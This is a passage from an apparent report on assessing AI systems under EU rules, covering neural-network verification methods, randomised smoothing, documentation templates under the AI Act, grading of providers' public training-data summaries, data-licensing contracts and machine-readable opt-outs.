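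This combination of bounding and splitting is called *branch and bound*. For networks built from such units it can be *complete*, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. But every unit whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion cases. The tool α,β-CROWN uses tighter bounds to reduce the splitting. It came first in the July 2026 contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

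Verification tools can be wrong too. The contest's organisers give 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds based on sampling, and its developer describes those results as "high-confidence but unsound". Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, so the real network may behave differently when a score is very close to the boundary. An assessor should ask which tool produced a proof and whether that tool allows for rounding.

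### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives the formula for the certified radius:

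*r* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is a cautious low estimate of the most common answer's share, and *p*₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. An invented example with a photograph of a stop sign shows how it works:

1. The tester makes 1,000 copies of the photograph, whose colour values run from 0 to 1, and adds noise of strength σ = 0.5 to each.
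2. The network answers "stop sign" for 950 copies.
3. Allowing for chance, the tester can be 95% confident that the true share is at least 93.7%. The runner-up's share is then at most 6.3%.
4. Φ⁻¹(0.937) is 1.53 and Φ⁻¹(0.063) is −1.53, so *r* = 0.25 × 3.06, or about 0.77.

No change to the photograph smaller than the radius, 0.77, can alter the most common answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If only 600 copies had produced "stop sign", the radius would have been about 0.09. Even if all 1,000 had, it would have been only 1.37, because 1,000 copies without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%.

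The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so a product that relies on it has to take that vote for every picture, which can mean running the network 1,000 times. If a provider sells the original network without the vote, the certificate does not cover that product. The certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong in this example, because it depends on random samples.

### How far the methods reach

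The networks in the 2026 contest ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to 138 million. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. For one set of tasks, the benchmark's organisers shrank two image transformers to about 70,000 parameters each, and these classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Hu and colleagues reached between one and two billion parameters by designing a network that is easy to certify. They use the *Lipschitz constant* K, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the simplest case, a network with two possible answers and a score of 0.6 is robust within a radius of 0.6/K. Researchers usually bound K for a deep network by multiplying the limits of its layers. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which reduces the radius to about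 0.0006. Hu and colleagues keep each layer's limit at 1, so the product stays at 1 however many layers they add. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

That radius is smaller than it sounds. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values. If an attacker changed all of them by the same amount, a radius of 1 would limit each change to less than one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which is too small to see.

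*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Distance is the sum of the changes to a picture's 3,072 colour values. The best earlier method reached a certified accuracy of 69.8% at a distance of 0.5, but only 29.2% at a distance of 3. Networks trained without noise scored about 10%, no better than guessing. The paper's own method improves on standard smoothing and is nearly ten times faster. However, a distance of 3 is only enough to turn three colour values from zero to full, far less than a sticker on a road sign would change.

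### Why "safe" and "fair" are hard to prove

With text, a small change can matter more than a large one. "Has a licence" and "has no licence" differ by one word, while two applications from the same electrician may share hardly any sentences. So no single value of ε separates the changes that should affect the ranking software from those that should not. A robustness proof would also have missed the problem with the new qualification for electricians, because those applications were a new kind rather than slightly altered versions of old ones.

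To prove that the software is safe, its provider would need an exact definition of a suitable applicant, and recruiters do not agree on one. At least one tool in the 2026 contest can check fairness properties, but someone must first choose a definition of "fair".

A provider could prove that changing an applicant's name never changes the ranking, most simply by removing names before the software reads the applications. Even with a valid proof, the software could unfairly rank women lower because of other clues, such as membership of a women's football club.

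### Proofs for the software around a model

Supporters of formal verification can reply that much of an AI system is ordinary software. The agent that tidies shared files has to send each deletion request to a program that checks its permissions. Engineers could prove that this program never deletes anything outside one folder, whatever the agent requests. The proof would still hold if the model were updated or an attacker took control of the agent, provided the agent had no other way to delete files.

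A company can't prove that an agent never deletes a file someone still needs, because "still needs" has no exact definition. It could instead make every deletion recoverable for 30 days and prove that the recovery always works. In a safety case, the proof would support the sub-claim that people can undo the agent's mistakes, and the company would only need to test how often the agent makes them. Proving that mistakes can be undone seems the most promising use of proofs for AI agents. It works less well for actions that nobody can undo. For example, an agent with permission to email applicants can still send them something false.

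*PerMIT* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's long-term memory, which an attacker could fill with harmful instructions. The paper uses Lean to check a guarantee about the agent's actions when it has a single user. It states that the check does not cover the version for several organisations or the paper's probability estimates. Certificates for AI systems would be more useful if they described their limits this clearly.

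Trying to write a proof can also reveal bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to translate the company's toolkit for building agents into formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They add that this did not prove the toolkit correct, because a proof about a translation covers the original only if the translation is accurate.

### What standards accept

The AI Act does not require mathematical proofs, and neither does the October 2025 draft of EN 18286. A provider can offer a proof as evidence that its own technical solution meets a legal requirement. The standard on accuracy and robustness, where proofs would fit best, is still in development. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, explains how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, but following it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

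Certification of ordinary software goes further. The highest assurance level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, requires a formally verified design. In aviation, a 2011 supplement called DO-333 lets developers use proofs in place of some tests. Both could apply to the software around a model, though neither was written for neural networks.

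Aviation may also be among the first fields to use proofs about networks themselves. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, supplied the 2026 contest with networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. In its task description, the company calls assessing such networks' correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that they have no unintended functions. Engineers can specify exactly the range in which the estimate must fall for given sensor readings, whereas recruiters have no such exact specification of a good electrician.

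## Filling in the documentation and training-data templates

Test results, proofs and risk assessments reach other people mainly through documents. A company that sells AI in the EU may have to prepare three of them. The *technical documentation* describes a high-risk system for authorities and notified bodies. The *Model Documentation Form* describes a general-purpose model for the Commission's AI Office and, in part, for companies that build on the model. Anyone can read the *public summary of training content*. Who reads each document matters because people can catch a false entry only if they see it and know something about the facts behind it.

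### The technical file for a high-risk system

Annex IV of the AI Act lists nine things the technical documentation must contain. The table applies them to the application-ranking software. Its last column shows what an employer could check without seeing the documentation.

| Point of Annex IV | What the provider writes | What the employer could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 General description | Purpose, versions, hardware, user interface, instructions | Most of it, by reading the instructions and using the software |
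| 2 Development | Design choices, models bought from others, origin and labelling of training data, signed test reports, security | Almost nothing |
| 3 Performance and limits | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable harms, human oversight | Accuracy, if it has enough applications of its own |
| 4 Choice of measures | Why "suitable applicants in the top half" is a sensible measure | Nothing |
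| 5 Risk management | The risks found and what the provider did about them | Nothing |
| 6 Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Whether rankings changed, by re-running old applications after an update |
| 7 Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | Whether the Official Journal cites those standards |
| 8 Declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the system meets the Act | That the statement exists |
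| 9 Monitoring after release | The plan for collecting evidence from use | Whether the provider ever asks it for results |

The employer receives the instructions, and for most Annex III uses the provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The rest of the file stays with the provider, which must keep it available to authorities for ten years.

An accurate file can help a reader find a fault that the provider missed. Under point 2, the provider describes where its training data came from and what they contain. An assessor who knew that the country was about to replace its electricians' qualification could have noticed that every application in the data listed the old one. But the reader has to look at the full results, because a summary can hide a fault, as happened with the faces over 70 in the emotion-recognition study.

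No provider needs an Annex IV file before December 2027, so no compulsory files exist yet to show how well companies complete them.

### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. Under the amended Article 11, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission has to create, and notified bodies must accept it. Article 11 sets no deadline for creating the form. A small provider that wants to start now should work from the full annex, because the simplified form will have to cover the same elements.

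The form should save writing, but it doesn't reduce the testing or risk management that the Act requires. A notified body that finds a short entry unconvincing can still ask for further evidence or tests. It will probably need to for some small providers, because a company with ten employees can sell software that ranks a million applicants.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Model Documentation Form is part of the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following the code is voluntary, but providers must use the template for the public summary of training data. A provider that does not sign the transparency chapter must still give authorities and business customers most of the same information under Article 53 of the AI Act, but can choose its own format.

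The form has six main groups of fields:

- *Identity and release*: the provider's legal name, the model's version, release dates, sales channels and licence. A customer can check most of this.
- *Properties*: the model's architecture, its size, and the inputs and outputs it handles. A customer can test the inputs and outputs, but can count the parameters only if the provider releases the model for download.
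- *Use*: intended and forbidden uses, and the hardware and software that the model needs. A customer can try out the technical requirements.
- *Training process*: the main steps, the design choices and the reasons for them. Only authorities see these.
- *Data*: the type, origin, amount and cleaning of the data, and checks for bias. Customers learn the types, the origins and the cleaning methods, but can rarely verify them.
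- *Computing power and energy*: how much of each the provider used. Only authorities see these figures.

The AI Office receives the form on request, and national authorities obtain it through the Office. Signatories also promise to answer customers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The public sees none of this unless the provider chooses to publish it.

The AI Office can find some errors by comparing fields. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. If the provider reported a tenth of that, the AI Office should ask why. The model may use only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which would explain the lower figure. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison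 because they don't see the exact number of parameters, tokens or calculations.

### The public summary of training content

Providers must publish a summary of training content even if they give their models away under an open-source licence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, sets out the fields they must fill in. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

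The summary is supposed to help people use their legal rights. An author might want to know whether a company trained on her books, and a forum member might want to know whether it trained on his posts.

| Section of the template | What the provider discloses | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Provider and model | Names, contact details, base model, release date | Nearly everything |
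| 1.3 Type and amount of data | Text, image, audio or video; one of three size ranges for each; languages; latest collection date | Very little |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets; a description of the rest | The contents of a named dataset, by downloading it |
| 2.2 Private datasets | For licensed data, only that it exists and its type; other datasets by name if publicly known | Little, unless the supplier speaks up |
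| 2.3 Scraped websites | Crawlers, their behaviour, dates, kinds of site, main domain names | A good deal, if website owners keep visitor logs |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services | Very little without an insider |
| 2.5–2.6 Synthetic and other data | AI models that generated training data; sources such as scanned books | Whether the named models exist |
| 3 Data processing | How the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Some opt-outs, from website logs |

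Some of the thresholds let a provider disclose very little. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so a provider that used 40 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each makes up 2.5%. The template forbids splitting a dataset to get below the limit, but a provider that used 40 separate datasets has not broken that rule.

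The list of scraped domains is the most useful part for an author or publisher. A large provider has to name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took. If it scraped 20 million domains, it would name 2 million, and the owners of the other 18 million couldn't learn from the list that their sites were scraped. A smaller company has to name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If it scraped the same number, it would name one in every 20,000.

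The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a site that isn't on the list, but providers can refuse. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the rule was unclear about how to measure size and whether to rank each type of content separately. Because video files are far larger than text files, a single ranking by file size could fill the list with video sites and leave out most newspapers.

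### Grading the first five documents

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although the duty to publish them had applied to new models for five months. They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also graded a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which closely resembled the template but lacked the official title, because a reader looking for the summary would probably take it for one.

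The researchers split the template into 242 questions, which they call metrics. An answer earned 1 point if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. They multiplied the points by a weight from 1 to 25, with the list of scraped domains weighted highest and the format of a date lowest. The results feed into two scores. The transparency score measures how fully and clearly the provider supplied the information, and the usefulness score measures whether readers can find, understand and act on it.

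Apertus, the Swiss model, had the best scores and Phi-4 the worst.

| Part of the document | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation of the whole document | 87.04% | 87.04% |
| General information | 74.62% | 70.59% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 3.70% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 53.85% |
| Scraped websites | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 8.89% |
| Data processing | 100% | 52.00% |
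| **Overall transparency** | **92.90%** | **33.30%** |
| **Overall usefulness** | **97.14%** | **24.54%** |

The two documents scored the same on presentation, so a reader who skimmed them could think them equally good. They differed in their entries about data. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the section on user data. Phi-4 still scored 100% for consistency, perhaps because a nearly empty document contains little that could conflict.

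One researcher scored each document, and a second checked the scores together with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because two people scoring separately might well have differed. The researchers also chose the weights using their own judgement. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a gap of almost 60 percentage points, though they might change the order of documents with similar scores.

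### What a score for "correctness" means

Blankvoort and colleagues score correctness, among other qualities, and define it as information being "accurate, validated, and reliable". But they had access only to the documents, not to any company's training data. According to the *Methodology* of the AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin that hosts the assessments, assessors assume an entry is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. They can lower the score later if evidence of an error turns up.

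A provider that had trained on its customers' chats but ticked "no" under user data would therefore get full marks for that answer. It might even outscore an honest competitor, because ticking "yes" leads to further questions on which a provider can lose points. Apertus seems to have earned its 100% for scraped websites by answering just one question, since the assessors marked the follow-up questions as not applicable. There is no reason to doubt Apertus's answer, but the score doesn't confirm it.

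The group's later assessment of an OpenAI model shows how far correctness scores can differ from scores for other qualities. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the summary scores 100% for correctness in five of eight sections. In one of those five, on public datasets, it scores 0% for clarity because OpenAI named only one dataset. The correctness score would be better described as a measure of whether any contradiction was found.

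Bria says it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The provider ticks one box to confirm that it has licences and another for the type of content. Bria's summary scored 86.97% for transparency and 94.74% for usefulness, although readers can learn almost nothing from it about which pictures the model was trained on.

The Commission asks for little information about licensed content because the rights holders signed the licences and already know about the use. That reasoning works for a photographer who licensed her pictures, provided the licence is valid, but not for the people in them, who signed no agreement with the AI company. It also doesn't help an advertising agency that wants to know whether the model was trained on enough pictures of older people to draw them well. The Commission lists both personal data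 and the diversity of training data among the reasons for the summary, so it could have required a general description of licensed content without asking for licensors' names.

### What the leading providers have published since

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that providers were playing for time until the AI Office could punish them. The dates support this. The leading developers had still published no summaries in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, days before enforcement began. (The AI Accountability Lab had already graded an earlier copy of the GPT-5.5 summary. OpenAI labelled the July copy "v1",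 so a reader can't tell from it that anything changed.)

The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80. The list includes all six providers that had no summary in January, as well as the Chinese companies ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

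The quality of the summaries has improved much less than their number. The six providers' graded summaries all get C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. A C+ requires a score of at least 60%, a C at least 50% and a D+ at least 40%. The best grades mostly belong to small companies and public projects. The French company Pleias, for example, has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness.

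The list also names 46 models that the group thinks lack a summary, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of these may not break the rules. Several models can share one summary if its contents would be identical, and a summary for a modified model only has to cover the added training data. But an outsider often can't tell which case applies. Google, for instance, published one document for a whole family of models. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future had warned of a related problem, that companies might present new models as updates to old ones to keep the extra time until August 2027.

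### OpenAI's entries for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of how a large provider fills in the form. OpenAI dated it 2 September, the day before the model went on sale, so it met the deadline. OpenAI completed every section. Some entries are specific, such as those naming its crawler, GPTBot, and three of its own models that produced synthetic data, but others are much less helpful.

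Under large public datasets, OpenAI names only Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Common Crawl publishes new collections regularly, and OpenAI does not give the version, so nobody can download the right one and search it. Under the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists only kinds of website, such as "document-hosting and sharing services". The template gives "example.com" as the format, so this entry clearly isn't what the Commission requested. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had listed the specific sites it crawled.

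The template has two boxes, "yes" and "no", for whether the provider holds commercial licences. OpenAI added a third, "other", and ticked that. It explained that it enters into broad partnerships, which may include access to archives.

The two entries on user data are easy to misread. OpenAI answers "no" to whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for its other products, explaining that it may use interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, subject to users' settings. The "no" may be literally true, because few people could have used GPT-6 Astra before its release, but someone who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats.

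The crawling dates show how even a brief entry can help an investigator. OpenAI gives the period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but the company did not exist until December 2015. This section of the template covers only pages collected by the provider or on its behalf, not ready-made public collections. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, OpenAI may have given the age of the pages or obtained older data from a contractor. The AI Office could settle the matter by asking OpenAI.

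### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office can ask for corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether a company used particular works, so an author who doesn't find her books in a summary can't expect the AI Office to search the training data for them.

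The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

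These requests are an early stage of enforcement, and Mätzler's article of 2 December still concerns the first round. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may improve accuracy more than any grading scheme, because an engineer who prepared the data can know that an entry is false.

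### A vague entry and a checkable one

The invented entries below show vague and useful versions side by side. They describe a provider whose crawler, ExampleBot, collected web pages about jobs and training. *Robots.txt* is a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit.

| Field | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | "Our own and our partners' crawlers" | "ExampleBot 2.1, from the IP addresses listed on our website" |
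| Period | "Various dates up to 2026" | "03/2026 to 08/2026" |
| Behaviour | "Designed to respect website preferences" | "Read robots.txt before each visit and skipped every page it disallowed" |
| Domains | "Recruitment sites, forums and official registers" | "300,000 domains. The attached file names the 30,000 from which we kept the most text" |

Suppose that in January 2026 the owner of a forum for electricians disallowed ExampleBot from crawling it. She finds her forum among the 30,000 domains in the provider's file, and her server's logs show that ExampleBot fetched hundreds of posts in May from the IP addresses the provider published. The addresses matter because anyone can write a crawler that uses the name ExampleBot. She can therefore prove that the provider's entry on behaviour is false without seeing any training data.

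It would be hard to disprove the vague version with the same logs. A crawler can be "designed to" respect preferences and still fail to follow them because of a mistake, and a phrase like "various dates" covers every visit.

Even with the checkable version, if the forum is not in the file, the provider may still have scraped it as one of the other 270,000 domains, or may have scraped it and deliberately left it out. In either case, the owner would have to rely on her logs. But the extra work for the provider is modest, since it should already know which sites its text came from in order to honour opt-outs.

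### Do templates reward completeness?

Voluntary documentation left many gaps. Developers have long published *model cards*, short descriptions of what a model is for, how they trained it and how well it works. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Blankvoort and colleagues, citing this analysis, note that only 44.2% of models had a card. The cards most often lacked sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact, which a careful buyer would want most.

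The largest companies have not become more open on their own initiative either. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of this drop may come from changes to the questions. Like the EU grades, the index rewards disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI the point for crawling because the company names GPTBot and explains how websites can opt out, regardless of whether GPTBot follows those opt-outs.

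A compulsory template improves on this by making documents comparable, because every provider faces the same questions. The gaps in Microsoft's data summary were obvious only because the template showed what should have been there. The answers also give investigators leads, such as a stated crawling period that begins before the company was founded.

A company that signs or publishes an answer can be caught in a false statement, unlike one that stays silent. The AI Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, so a lawyer who wants to avoid false statements will prefer vague ones. For example, OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" several kinds of filter, which is true even if it used only one. Liability for false statements therefore makes answers more accurate only if the AI Office also penalises answers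 too vague to be false.

Critics say templates reward completeness over substance. The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations, and the grades partly support this. GPT-5.5's summary scored 82% for completeness on public datasets, although it named only one. The researchers' method adds slightly to the problem because it gives points for optional fields and treats unverified answers as correct.

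The evidence so far favours keeping the template and enforcing it more strictly. It has led companies that were disclosing less each year to produce documents that didn't exist before. Most of the increase came around the date when fines became possible, which suggests that the companies respond to enforcement. The obvious next step is for the AI Office to reject any document that names no domains where it should list them, which would require no technical investigation.

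### Trade secrets

Providers have a serious argument against disclosing more. Choosing and mixing training data takes a lot of money and skill, and a competitor that knew how a provider had done it could copy it. The Commission accepted much of this argument and does not require providers to reveal the proportions of their sources, how they filtered the data or the names of private datasets that are not publicly known.

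Before the Commission wrote the template, the European think tank Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification for withholding information that people have legitimate reasons to want. It is right about the domain names, because the website owners most affected can already see visits from OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in their logs. A competitor, however, would value the combined list and the weight of each site in it. A provider could protect the weights by listing the names alphabetically. It could protect the combined list from casual copying with a search page that answers for one domain at a time, but the present template requires the list itself.

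Some companies probably also fear lawsuits. That fear is understandable, but it isn't a trade-secret argument, since one purpose of the summary is to help rights holders enforce their rights. In a current case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and the Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court but does not bind it, concludes that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, and therefore treats the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible. Before deciding what to sue over, a publisher in that position could use a proper list or search page to find out whether a company had scraped its site.

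## Licensing data and recording where it came from

A publisher can learn from a public list of scraped websites that a company copied its articles, but not whether the company had the right to. Showing that right requires a licence or a legal exception, and records that link each file to the one that covers it. Official bodies and industry groups now offer templates for licences and records. Nearly all of these templates rely on a statement from the data supplier, which the buyer can seldom check.

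### The European contract templates

The EU's Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products such as cars and pumps, required the European Commission to write model contract terms. The Commission released them on 29 October 2026 in its *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*. The Official Journal published them on 6 November as Recommendation 2026/2394, according to a post by the documentation centre CDE Universitat de València (2026). Three of the four sets of terms cover data that companies must share by law. The fourth covers voluntary sharing of any kind of data, so it is the one that suits an AI developer buying a training set.

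Nobody has to use these terms, and the parties may change any clause, so a contract can carry the template's name without its protections. *Data Sharing Agreement based on the Model Contractual Terms* (2025), published by the pump maker ProMinent, is an amended version of an earlier draft. Amending a template is proper, but the other party should compare the two texts line by line before signing.

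Public bodies can use a separate set of model clauses when they buy AI systems. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports that a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the first draft in September 2023 and an update on 5 March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version, the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is marked as a working document and not an official position. The procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds the accompanying commentary little help in fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract.

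The table compares the two. The Data Act column follows the European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025), the text approved in November 2025. Anyone drafting a contract should therefore use the wording of the October 2026 version.

| Point | Data Act terms for voluntary sharing | Clauses for public purchase of high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The seller lists all sources and declares that it holds sufficient rights, including permissions for other people's data | The supplier documents where the training data came from and how it obtained them |
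| Permitted use | Named purposes, or any lawful purpose if the data are not personal | The supplier may use the public body's data only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more |
| Onward transfer | Forbidden unless the contract allows a stated use; recipients must then accept equivalent duties | No separate clause, so only the limit on use applies |
| Deletion | When a time-limited right ends, the buyer deletes all copies and backups, and certifies this in writing on request | The supplier destroys the public body's data on request and gives evidence if asked |
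| Audit | Optional, and limited to the buyer's security measures | Once a year or after a substantial modification, with staff interviews and access to premises |

### What the promises are worth

The notes to the Data Act terms explain that a buyer needs a declaration of rights because it is generally "unable to verify the legality of such Data and their origin". The declaration doesn't make verification possible, but it determines who pays if it turns out to be false. A seller that discovers an error has to report it and correct it if possible. Otherwise, the contract ends for the affected data, and the buyer may be able to claim damages. These remedies are of little use to a developer that has already trained a model on the data, especially if the seller is a small firm without the money to pay damages.

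The deletion clause covers copies and backups but not models, so a developer could delete every file, sign the certificate and go on selling a model trained on them. A seller who wants the model retrained or withdrawn needs to write that into the contract. The certificate also doesn't prove that the files were deleted, only that someone signed it.

The audit clause lets the seller check the buyer's security but gives the buyer no right to inspect the seller's licences. The seller only has to pass on information about the data's origin that it has readily available. A buyer should ask to see the underlying licences before paying, while it can still refuse the deal.

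The procurement clauses are stronger on this point because they let the public body's auditor interview the supplier's staff and let the public body publish the conclusions. The supplier must also cover third-party claims over copyright or personal data. But the public body pays the auditor and normally the supplier's costs, so small authorities may never use their right to an audit.

Contracts of either kind bind only the people who sign them. UNCITRAL, the UN commission that drafts model trade law, is working on international rules for data contracts, and a bracketed passage in its draft limits the rules to the rights and duties of the provider and the recipient. An author whose book ends up in a dataset can't enforce the seller's promises because she hasn't signed the contract, but those promises don't take away her copyright.

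### China's contracts and register

China's National Data Administration issued four draft contracts in April 2025, including one for supplying data and one for processing data on someone else's behalf, according to Trivium China's *NDA releases draft standard contracts for data transactions* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Administration opened consultation on draft model contract* lists what the draft supply contract covered, which included the type and scope of the data, ownership and rights of use, confidentiality and security. SESEC's *China Releases Model Contracts to Standardize Data Trading and Transactions* reports that the government released its model contracts on 4 July. Like the European ones, they are not binding. The contract for data brokers, the National Data Administration's *数据中介服务合同（示范文本）* (2025), states that it is only recommended and that the parties may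 add, change or delete clauses.

China is also building an outside check on the seller's account, which the European templates lack. Under trial guidelines on registering data property, translated in JETRO's *データ財産権登録業務指針（試行）* (2026), a registrar examines a dataset's description, source and claimed rights before recording who holds those rights. The April 2026 draft created no new enforceable right. A certificate might still help a company list data as an asset or borrow against it, according to National Law Review's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026).

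That gives companies a reason to register, but also to overstate what they own. A registrar who reads the paperwork can notice that a licence is missing, but would find it much harder to tell that the licensor had copied the data from a third company.

### A label for each dataset

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, Mastercard and Walmart, took a different approach. Its Data Provenance Standards, released as version 1.0 in 2024, contain no promises between buyer and seller. They are a list of facts that should travel with a dataset, and in 2025 the standards body OASIS set up a committee to develop them further. The fields fall into three groups:

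- *Source*: the dataset's title, its identifier and who issued it.
- *Provenance*: where the data originally came from, when, and by what method.
- *Use*: the licence, the intended use, where to find records of consent, and limits on where anyone may store or process the data.

These fields make it easier to trace a fault. If a court finds that one website's articles were unlawful to use, a developer with good records can find every dataset that contains them in an afternoon, while a developer without records may have to search billions of files. But as with any template, an entry can fit the format and still be wrong, for instance when someone copies the licence from an earlier record without checking it.

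### Opting out by machine

Most web pages in training sets are used without a contract. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for *text and data mining* (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rights holder has reserved that use. Reservations for online material must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

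The oldest tool, robots.txt, dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal specification for it in 2022. Robots.txt is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. Its rules also apply to named crawlers rather than to purposes, so a site owner who wants to appear in search results but stay out of training sets has to know which name controls which use. Google, for example, created a separate name, Google-Extended, to let owners make this choice.

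Newer protocols are designed to let owners specify directly the purposes for which their content may be used. The TDM Reservation Protocol, developed by a World Wide Web Consortium community group, lets an owner reserve text and data mining rights for all or part of a site and link to licence terms. An IETF group has been working since 2025 on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI use.

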